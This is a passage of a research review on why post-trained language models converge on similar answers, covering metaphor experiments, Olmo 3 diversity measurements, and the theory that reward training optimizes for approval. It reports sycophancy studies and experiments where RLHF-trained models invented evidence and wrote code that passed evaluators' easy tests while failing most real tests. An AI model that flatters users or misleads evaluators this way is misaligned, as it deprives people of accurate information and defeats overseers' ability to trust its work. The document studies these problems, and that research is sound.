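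Counting ideas avoids the threshold problem. For the request "Write a metaphor involving time", the paper prints one answer from each of the four models at each of the three stages, and all twelve compare time to a river. The sample is small, but the comparison was already common before preference training began.

### Teaching only the format of a metaphor

If the preference for rivers appears after SFT, SFT could have either created or uncovered it. To find out which, Fortier and colleagues ran their own SFT on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 950 general examples from LIMA, a small dataset that contains no requests for metaphors, and added 30 examples in the format "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images they expected for those topics. They then asked the trained model for 100 metaphors on each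 topic.

The model still repeated certain images, most often comparing time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. On average, the most common image for a concept made up 39% of its metaphors, though hope had no strong favourite. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 lowered the average to 28% but left the favourites the same. The training examples can't have supplied these images, so the model must have learned the associations in pretraining.

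The next experiment added a single metaphor on each topic to the training data. When that metaphor used the image that was already most common for the topic, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%. The last version used food images, such as time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake from a bakery that has closed. The model never reproduced them, even though the test request matched the training request word for word.

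These runs used a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights. Fortier and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with full fine-tuning, which updates the whole model, and the food images again appeared in 0% of answers. The table shows how often the favourite image appeared in that repeat.

| Topic and favourite | No example on the topic | One example using the favourite | One example using food |
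|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

The last column complicates the paper's conclusion that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. No food image became common, but every favourite became less common, and the photograph's share fell by more than half. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of this, but one unusual example per topic seems to have made the answers more varied without the model copying it.

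The model did adopt food images when the same example appeared five to seven times in the training data, which is less than 1% of about 990 examples. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a strong test, because the favourite images need none. That is a fair point about the origin of the river image, but it doesn't show that SFT data can't create a favourite. The SFT data for Olmo 3 contain more than two million examples, and an image that their writers liked could appear hundreds of times. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model adopts a familiar idea from far fewer examples than an unfamiliar one.

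The set-up was also not completely free of evaluators. Claude, an assistant that had itself gone through reward training, wrote the metaphors in the training data, and the Tülu 3 reward model selected the checkpoint to test. Neither could have introduced the river metaphor directly, but both may have favoured conventional writing.

### Prompting base models

Fortier and colleagues then looked for the same favourites in base models, which have had no fine-tuning. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B with three prompts. The basic prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", which the model had to complete. The few-shot prompt put three well-known metaphors first (life as a journey, love as a battlefield, anger as a fire). The assistant prompt was the basic one with "Sure! Happy to help." in front.

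The basic prompt produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. With the assistant prompt, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, while Olmo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. The favourites were weaker on other topics, where all three models most often compared doubt to a shadow (30% to 51% of completions) and language to a bridge (21% to 56%). The models had no SFT or reward training, so a few words of context are enough to make a base model repeat the same comparisons.

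It is less clear that this is the same phenomenon as mode collapse in an assistant. A base model predicts what comes next, and after three clichés the most likely continuation is a fourth. A further test supports this reading. When the examples were another set of common metaphors, 82% of Llama's completions used a river and 17% used a thief. With less conventional examples, 27% used the river, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other images. So the base model could produce both clichés and unusual metaphors, depending on the prompt, whereas a post-trained model uses the river even when the prompt contains no clichés.

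The favourites also changed during tuning. After the format-only SFT, Llama kept its base favourites for time and doubt, but its favourite for language changed from a bridge to a map, for nostalgia from a time machine to a photograph, and for hope from a light to a compass. The favourite of Olmo 3's base model was the thief, but all six printed answers from post-trained Olmo models use the river. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several strong associations, and that the prompt or the SFT data brings out one of them. If so, pretraining supplies the possible images, but later training has a large influence on which one becomes the favourite. Their preliminary check found that an image's frequency in pretraining text doesn't by itself predict which one that will be.

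Pretraining text now includes writing by AI assistants. Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because it had seen more instruction-like text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on those models, documents that about 16% of the tokens in the last stage of the 7B model's base training came from scientific papers into which the developers had inserted tasks written by OLMo 2 Instruct, an earlier post-trained model. A habit found in a recent base model could therefore have started in another model's reward training.

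### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues included the base model when they compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Each checkpoint answered each request 16 times, and the main measure was the average embedding distance between those answers.

The checkpoints belong to three model lines. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much variety each stage removed or added, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

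| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss came from imitating examples. The Instruct line lost less at SFT and much more at DPO, and ended slightly lower. The two lines aren't independent. The developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model after that model's own SFT, so the 38% combines an earlier fall of 62% with a partial recovery of variety from further SFT on different data.

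The pattern also depended on the task. For one-sentence news summaries, the distance between Instruct's answers fell from 0.45 in the base model to 0.28 after SFT and 0.08 after DPO. For stories, it fell from 0.54 to 0.28 after SFT and only to 0.20 by the end of training, so SFT accounted for more than three quarters of the drop. Writing a metaphor is closer to writing a story than to summarising news.

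Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when a model loses its variety, but not how much it has left at the end. They suggest that DPO removed little variety from Think because SFT had left little to remove. If so, better SFT data alone wouldn't preserve variety, because preference training would remove much of what SFT had spared. Preferences would then have an important role even though the study found the steepest loss before them. However, Instruct's DPO data also included pairs judged by a GPT model and conversations of several turns, which Think's did not, so some of Instruct's larger loss may come from the preferences themselves.

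The researchers also tested whether writing out the reasoning made Think's answers alike. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, which forced them to answer at once, and compared only the final answers. On most tasks this restored little or no variety. The exception was summarisation, where the distance between summaries of the same Reddit post doubled from 0.16 to 0.32. But the summaries were also much worse without reasoning, so much of the added variety may have come from failed attempts.

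### Imitating a few teachers

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early loss to the fact that two models wrote its SFT answers. Training a student model on a teacher model's answers is called distillation. SFT trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, so a student that matched them perfectly would be exactly as repetitive as its teacher.

Suppose one teacher compares time to a river in 95% of its answers and to a pickpocket in 5%. A student that copies it perfectly has an effective number of about 1.2 metaphors. If the developer adds the same number of answers from a second teacher that uses a weaver in 95% and the pickpocket in 5%, the student's effective number rises to about 2.4. If the second teacher also uses the river in 95%, the number stays at 1.2 however many examples the developer adds, so more teachers increase variety only if their preferences differ.

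Think's teachers were QwQ-32B, from the developers of Qwen, and DeepSeek-R1. The Olmo developers mostly divided the work between the two models by subject. *Olmo 3* lists QwQ for code, precise instructions and most of the mathematics, and R1 for chat and safety. A request for a metaphor would normally count as chat, so R1 was in effect the student's only teacher for such requests. The developers also had to filter out answers that mentioned other model developers, which shows how readily a teacher's traits get into the data.

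For Instruct, Karouzos and colleagues describe a broader set of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. But according to *Olmo 3*, the developers replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. The dataset still drew on several sources, but perhaps on fewer teachers than Karouzos and colleagues assume in their comparison. Instruct's data also had no reasoning traces and added examples of calling outside tools. Any of these differences could have helped variety recover. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to use more teachers, and also say that researchers still need to test such changes to the data directly.

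Imitation can also make models from different companies alike. If two developers train models on answers from GPT-4o, both models learn the metaphors it uses most, even if the companies share no reward model, raters or preference data. Other models can then be trained on those models' answers, so the same metaphors may pass through several generations.

SFT and reward training are hard to treat as rival causes when the SFT data comes from a teacher model that was itself trained with rewards. DeepSeek trained R1 partly with reward models, and OpenAI uses human feedback to train its GPT models. If reward training narrowed the teacher's answers, a student can pick up the same narrowness through SFT without any reward training of its own. Stage-by-stage measurements of the student would then show the loss of diversity at SFT, even though reward training caused it in the teacher. The same uncertainty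 applies to text-davinci-002.

In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment, people wrote the SFT examples, and the large loss of diversity came with RLHF. In Olmo 3's Think line, a narrow set of models wrote the examples, and the larger loss came with SFT. The tasks and base models also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the results are what one would expect if the writer of the examples matters more than the SFT method.

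### More words, fewer meanings

Olmo 3's answers on other open-ended tasks followed the same pattern as its stories, with wording growing more varied as meaning narrowed. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, the length-corrected count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in the final Think model, while the embedding distance between answers fell from 0.41 to 0.09.

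Part of the explanation is probably that base models repeat themselves within a single answer. In the follow-up to janus's post, most of the older davinci model's continuations of one story either reached the same event or fell into a loop of three or four sentences. Such loops lower the count of distinct sequences, even if each of the 16 answers loops on a different subject. Post-training removes most of the loops and produces fluent prose with a wide vocabulary, so the count rises even if all the answers make the same points in the same order.

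The rise doesn't occur on every task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the count fell from 0.45 to 0.32 in the Think line, and the embedding distance also fell. There are few ways to write out a short calculation, and some of the base model's variety on these problems consisted of wrong answers.

### What the reinforcement learning rewarded

RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence than it looks that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety, because a model that changes little can easily keep its variety. On the same GSM8K problems, the base model was right on 56% of first attempts, the six RL-Zero models on 50% to 61%, and the final Think model on 93%. In creative writing, a language model judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time. *Olmo 3* does report large gains on harder competition mathematics, using prompts designed for these models,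 so the training did have an effect, but it didn't extend to most of the tasks on which Karouzos and colleagues measured variety.

The rewards also differed from those in RLHF because most came from automatic checkers, including some that verified whether a reply followed its formatting instructions. Reinforcement learning could narrow answers considerably where a checker applied. On GSM8K, Instruct's last stage reduced variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

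Some rewards did come from a judge, Qwen3 32B, which scored answers to general chat requests between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing them with a reference answer. These requests made up 20% of the total in Think's reinforcement learning and 29% in Instruct's. Instruct, with the larger share, lost a little variety at this stage, while Think gained a little. This is weak evidence that the judge was responsible, because there are only two models and they differ in many other ways.

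The RL-Zero model labelled "General" is the study's closest test of training for approval. Across the 15 tasks, it kept an average of about 85% of the base model's variety, the lowest of the six by a small margin. It kept 97% in stories and 91% in answers on contested topics. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, it kept only 49%, but the models trained on code and on formatting instructions lost nearly as much there, so a judge's taste can't fully explain the loss. *Olmo 3* also appears to use "general" for a run that mixed chat with mathematics, code and formatting tasks, in which case a judge supplied only some of the rewards.

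None of these stages used a reward model trained on human choices, so the results of Karouzos and colleagues provide little evidence about how much variety such a reward model would remove from a language model that still had plenty. They do show that a language model can lose most of its variety before reinforcement learning, and that rewards for checkable answers needn't remove much more.

### An experiment to separate the causes

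A direct test would start with a base model pretrained on as little chatbot writing as possible. Researchers would train three copies on the same SFT requests but give each copy a different set of answers. The first copy would imitate many human writers, the second a teacher model before its reward training, and the third the same teacher afterwards. Comparing the second and third copies would show how much narrowing a student inherits from its teacher's reward training, which comparing stages within a single model cannot show.

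Each copy would then go through several separate runs of reinforcement learning, with the same requests and number of steps but different rewards. One run would use a reward model trained on human choices, another an automatic checker where the requests allow it, and a third random rewards. The random-reward run would show any narrowing that comes from the training procedure rather than from what it rewards. This run is practical, since the Olmo developers have already trained their base model on random rewards to check whether test questions had leaked into its training data.

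*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes close to the second half of this design. Starting from one base model, Qwen3-4B, it compares SFT with reinforcement learning on checkable problems and on chat requests, using either a verifier or a reward model, with 5,000 examples or requests in each case. It compares the models' performance, but the same models would suit a study of variety. Such a study would have to account for quality, because a difference in variety between two models of very different quality would be hard to interpret. On one open-ended benchmark, the model trained on chat requests with a reward model scored 79.4, while the one trained with SFT on chat examples scored 12.6.

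The researchers would need to measure embedding similarity, count the ideas in the answers, and repeat each run with several random seeds. If the copy that imitated people stays varied until it is trained with the reward model, then reward training is itself a cause of sameness. If the copy with the reward-trained teacher is already the least varied after SFT, much of the sameness that now appears at SFT comes from the teacher's reward training. If the copy that imitated many people and received no reward mostly compares time to a river, while the people it imitated did not, the preference comes from pretraining.

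## The view that models are trained for approval rather than understanding

A third view is that reward training makes a model good at winning evaluators' approval, which it can do without helping anybody understand anything. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher behind RLHF, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put a version of this argument to an audience in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that both called RLHF a temporary fix, because it gives a model an incentive to score highly rather than to help. Hinton added that producing "answers that humans like" doesn't ensure that a system pursues the goals its developers intended. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

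The two speakers worried mainly about losing control of powerful AI, not about repetitive writing. But if evaluators' approval shapes how models answer, it could also explain why so many answers sound the same.

### How a reaction becomes a reward

On this view, a reward records an evaluator's reaction to an answer, which depends on what the evaluator can notice in the time available. Training therefore favours answers that evaluators approve of, whether or not the answers deserve it.

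Suppose a factual question has two likely answers, one correct but plain and the other wrong but confident. Evaluators who check the facts always choose the correct answer, and those who don't always choose the confident one. If 30% of them check, the wrong answer's reward is about 0.85 higher. With a beta of 0.1, a reference model that gave the correct answer 80% of the time would give it less than 0.1% of the time at the optimum. If 60% check, it would give the correct answer 99.6% of the time. The outcome in this example depends on whether most evaluators check, so the argument is strongest for questions on which most evaluators would miss the error.

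Evaluators can overlook repetition even when a prompt, such as "Write a metaphor about time", leaves no factual errors to miss. A person who compares two answers sees each of them once. The answer that compares time to a river may well be the better of the two, but the evaluator can't see from the comparison that the model gives the same metaphor to everyone who asks.

### Three meanings of "understanding"

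When people say that models are trained for approval rather than understanding, they may use "understanding" to mean that the answer is right, that the reader comes away understanding the subject, or that the model has grasped the reason for a rule it follows. One of these can be true without the others. A bare "77" is the right sum of the primes below 20, but it teaches the reader nothing about primes. A model might also learn not to flatter people about their poems, yet flatter them about their business plans because it never learned what was wrong with flattery.

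Most of the evidence concerns correctness, which researchers can measure with an answer key. Measuring a reader's understanding requires testing the reader afterwards, which few studies do. It is harder still to establish whether a model has grasped a reason, because researchers must infer this from its behaviour in situations that training didn't cover.

### Agreement in preference data

The best-known early evidence concerns sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then switched to India after the user expressed doubt. Assistants also repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, although they could name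 the real poet when asked, so ignorance can't explain either error.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and then used a regression to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

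"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging responses to someone else's mistaken belief and had no internet access, so they must have preferred the false answers because they were persuaded, not because they felt flattered.

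A larger analysis makes the pull towards agreement look weaker and less general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable or the less agreeable of the two. In the remaining pairs, the answers were equally agreeable.

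| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing models | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that annotators like flattery and models learn to supply it. But they warn that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general.

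### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of the approval argument. People judged a model's work from before and after RLHF, on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

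The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest unit tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a couple of simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
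|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After the model was trained on verdicts, evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between two answers. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test that the evaluator wrote. It passed 26.8% of the full test suite, against 58.3% for the original model's program.

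These results bear on two of the meanings of understanding. The answers didn't become more correct, and readers were more often wrong about which answers were correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

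Giving raters more time may not be enough to fix the reward. The people whose verdicts were used to train the first reward model had no time limit, yet the resulting model still misled the evaluators in the test. Those evaluators had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which few people can do, so they had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. They would probably have caught more errors with a short passage or much more time. The experiment also covered only two tasks and used small models with about seven billion parameters.

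### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

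OpenAI's tests before release didn't detect the model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users. Approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release the model, so both were prone to mistaking sycophancy for quality.

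The episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data than many retellings suggest. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed, but it published no experiment that separated their effects. OpenAI also said that another reward had been limiting the flattery, so the effect of reward training depends on which signals a developer combines and how it weights them.

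### Sycophancy in current models

Sycophancy is still common in 2026, though estimates of its frequency vary widely with the test. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight recent models over five messages, for example by insisting without new evidence that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose. The models failed the sycophancy test in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 such conversations, and GPT-6 Astra failed in 27%. These rates overstate the problem in ordinary use because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one of them, kept that one.

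*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports sycophancy rates from 5% to 56% across 17 models on its own test, with lower rates in more capable models. Gemini 3 Flash, an earlier member of the family that came last in *FIGS*, had the lowest rate. Newer models are not always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy rose from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5, then fell back to about the 2.0 level in Gemini 3.0.

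In the broadest survey, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 opening messages, each from a user already leaning towards one option in a decision. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance had shown no significant trend since 2024.

### Which stage of training adds sycophancy

If training for approval caused sycophancy, sycophancy should rise mainly during preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the published checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The table shows the results averaged over the three models.

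| What the test counts as sycophantic | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validating or sparing the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine pairings of a model and a test, by 4.2 points on average. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had almost all of their final tendency to validate users, and they abandoned correct answers less often than the base models did. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data matter more than human preferences. Sharma and colleagues had earlier noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

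This finding seriously weakens the claim that each model learns to please people during its own reward training. It doesn't rule out approval as the original cause, because a model can learn flattery as well as narrowness by imitating a reward-trained teacher model.

Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during reinforcement learning, the largest rise after supervised fine-tuning. That stage mostly used automatic checkers, but a language model judged some answers, so training for approval may have contributed. Tülu 3's scores rose by no more than 1.5 points on any test at the same stage.

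### Replies to the argument

Defenders of preference training can answer that people's approval of a response is usually good evidence that it helped them. People tend to prefer true answers to false ones when they can tell the difference, as they did in Sharma and colleagues' data. They also don't want endless flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann gave some participants a more sycophantic chatbot, and those participants rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that existing models may already provide about as much validation as users like. That is reassuring about future models, but it is also what one would expect if companies had already tuned their models for approval.

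The same experiment provides rare evidence on whether readers benefit. Its 1,500 participants made economic decisions with or without a chatbot's advice. On tasks with a correct answer, advice from the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, even though it favoured what people already believed. This is compatible with the findings of Wen and colleagues, who compared a model before and after RLHF rather than advice with no advice. An assistant can leave people better informed than they would be alone even if its training makes its remaining errors harder to spot.

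Another reply is that good presentation is part of explaining, so an evaluator who rewards it isn't being fooled. The misconception experiment supports this, since corrections beat endorsements far more often once they included reasons, and giving reasons is surely worth rewarding. In the programming experiment, however, evaluators approved more programs after training even though the faulty ones had become harder to read.

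When a checker can determine whether an answer is right, developers can avoid relying on an evaluator's reaction. Training on true correctness worked well for Wen and colleagues, but their flawed programming reward also came from an automatic checker. It ran two easy tests, and the model learned to pass easy tests. A checker is an improvement only if it covers what people care about, and there may be no suitable check for a metaphor, a condolence letter or advice about a marriage. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects better graders to help for only the next few generations of models.

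### Teaching the reasons for rules

OpenAI has moved towards the third meaning of understanding, in which a model grasps why a rule exists. On October 29, 2026, it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. Current models don't yet fully follow the revised document, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Reuters.

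OpenAI's revised Model Spec organises its guidance around five values and retires much of the detailed guidance on style (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities. It also warns against the opposite mistake, in which a model privately decides what someone really wants. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI cut or reduced material on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity as if these were matters of style.

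A published document doesn't show what a model has learned, and fewer written style rules won't necessarily make answers more varied if the training data still favour one style. *FIGS* provides some indirect evidence. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64% to 7%. But in a separate set of conversations, its failures to acknowledge the feelings and circumstances users had described rose from 5.5% to 42%. A model that understood why flattery is harmful could presumably stop flattering without becoming cold. A longer prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided most of the coldness, so the model could combine them. However, the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, and following detailed instructions isn't the same as understanding the reasons behind them.

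### From approval to sameness

None of these sycophancy experiments measured how varied the responses were. The claim that training for approval makes responses more alike therefore depends on a further assumption about what evaluators prefer, and that assumption is different for repetition within one model than for convergence between models.

A model can repeat itself even when its evaluators disagree. Suppose half of a company's evaluators choose the river over the pickpocket 80% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. A single reward model fitted to all their choices predicts a 60% preference for the river. If the language model starts with a 60/40 split in favour of the river and beta is 0.1, the optimal model gives the river in about 99% of answers, although half of the evaluators mostly preferred the pickpocket. If the second group had chosen the river 20% of the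 time, the two groups' preferences would have cancelled out and the 60/40 split would have remained.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

Models from different companies converge only if the companies' evaluators tend to prefer the same answers. If a rival's evaluators chose the pickpocket 60% of the time, its model would end up giving the pickpocket in more than 97% of answers, and the two models would not converge.

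Evidence is mixed on whether evaluators share the same preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreement varied in size between groups of raters and reversed on some kinds of claim. However, the groups judged different conversations under different instructions, so their tastes may differ less than these results suggest. Zhang and colleagues found a typicality bias in several preference datasets. This may be a shared taste, in which case it would push separate companies' models towards a similar style. Tastes in length, layout and particular words could also be shared, but each would need separate evidence.

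Human agreement may matter less as developers replace human judges with language models. Companies that use the same judge share its preferences, even if their customers have little in common. A judge's instructions also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against rubrics for values they had selected as likely to reward agreement, such as empathy and social harmony. Rubrics that emphasised a value produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played it down. For randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

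Sycophancy can make a model's answers more varied. An assistant that agrees with everyone tells a user who leans towards saving to save and a user who leans towards spending to spend. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants praised an argument if the user liked it and criticised the same argument if the user disliked it. Evidence of sycophancy therefore supports the idea that models share a habit of siding with the user much better than the idea that they all give the same answers.

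## The view that much of the narrowing is useful

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are bad, such as one that drifted from George W. Bush to gambling law. Some researchers therefore doubt that users lose much when tuned models give more uniform answers. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) attribute most of the apparent loss of variety to two improvements. Tuned models stop giving irrelevant or unhelpful answers, and they combine information that a base model spreads over several replies into one long reply.

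### Errors removed and real narrowing

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety consisted of errors, using six tasks on which a program can check the answers. For each request, they took 16 answers and calculated the average embedding distance between all of them and between the correct ones only. For example, if the distance between all answers falls from 0.40 in the base model to 0.20 in the tuned model, and the distance between correct answers falls from 0.30 to 0.15, the fall among correct answers is 0.15, or 75% of the overall fall of 0.20. They count that 75% as genuine narrowing and the other 25% as the removal of errors.

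| Test | Task | Share of the fall that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions about format | 83.4% |
| Three mathematics tests | Solving problems with one answer | 57–64% |
| MBPP | Writing short programs | 38% |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | Under 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both sides are partly right, and that the balance depends on the task. On IFEval, where an answer is correct if it obeys the formatting instructions, most of the narrowing was a real loss of variety among correct answers. Those answers could have stayed varied, because such instructions leave a model free to say many different things. A request for a metaphor leaves similar freedom, so the removal of errors probably explains less of the loss there than in programming.

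The percentages are rough. Averages in the paper's appendix imply larger shares of genuine narrowing on IFEval and MBPP, so the 38% in particular may be too low. The HumanEval calculation needs at least two correct answers to a problem, but the base model's attempts succeeded only 1.6% of the time. Its figure therefore comes from the few problems it solved more than once, which were probably the easier ones.

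Embeddings can also miss differences between programs. When the researchers compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead, the average difference fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the final Think model. This doesn't hurt someone who needs one working program, but it might hurt someone looking for an alternative approach.

### Counting only good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count only good answers towards diversity. The simplest version of their measure, "effective semantic diversity", is the number of different good answers divided by the total number of answers. Suppose a base model gives 50 answers to "Write a metaphor about time", and 10 are usable and contain 8 different metaphors. Its score is 8/50, or 0.16. If 48 of a tuned model's 50 answers are usable and contain 12 different metaphors,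 its score is 0.24. The tuned model's usable answers are far more repetitive, but a user who reads all 50 answers finds more different good metaphors.

They tested this on 108 programming tasks with no fixed goal. Each task described the input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and asked for a function that did something with it. The models wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs. Running the programs meant that no language model had to judge whether two answers differed.

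Tuned models scored higher than their base models on this measure. Preference-tuned models scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than SFT models, although they scored 1.86 lower on an embedding measure that ignored quality. The gain over SFT came mainly from models trained with reinforcement learning, since the difference between DPO and SFT wasn't statistically significant. But when Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models, so they scored higher overall because more of their programs worked.

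The standard for a good program was low, since a function that counts the items in its input would pass. The main comparisons also used a version of the measure that averages over pairs of programs. The formula for this version, as printed, counts a working program and a broken one as different, so it doesn't fully exclude variety caused by errors.

GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of stories written for 100 creative writing prompts and how much each pair of stories differed. Each pair's score was its difference rating multiplied by both quality ratings. Preference-tuned models again scored higher than SFT models, by 1.54 standard deviations, although their stories differed much less.

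Multiplying by quality twice gives quality a lot of influence on the score. If two stories each have a quality rating of 0.5 and the difference between them is 0.6, the pair scores 0.15. If tuning raises both ratings to 0.9 and cuts the difference to 0.4, the score rises to about 0.32. The measured diversity has more than doubled even though the stories have become more alike. A higher score therefore doesn't mean readers will notice more variety. The score also depends on a language model's quality ratings, which may favour the same polished style that preference training rewards.

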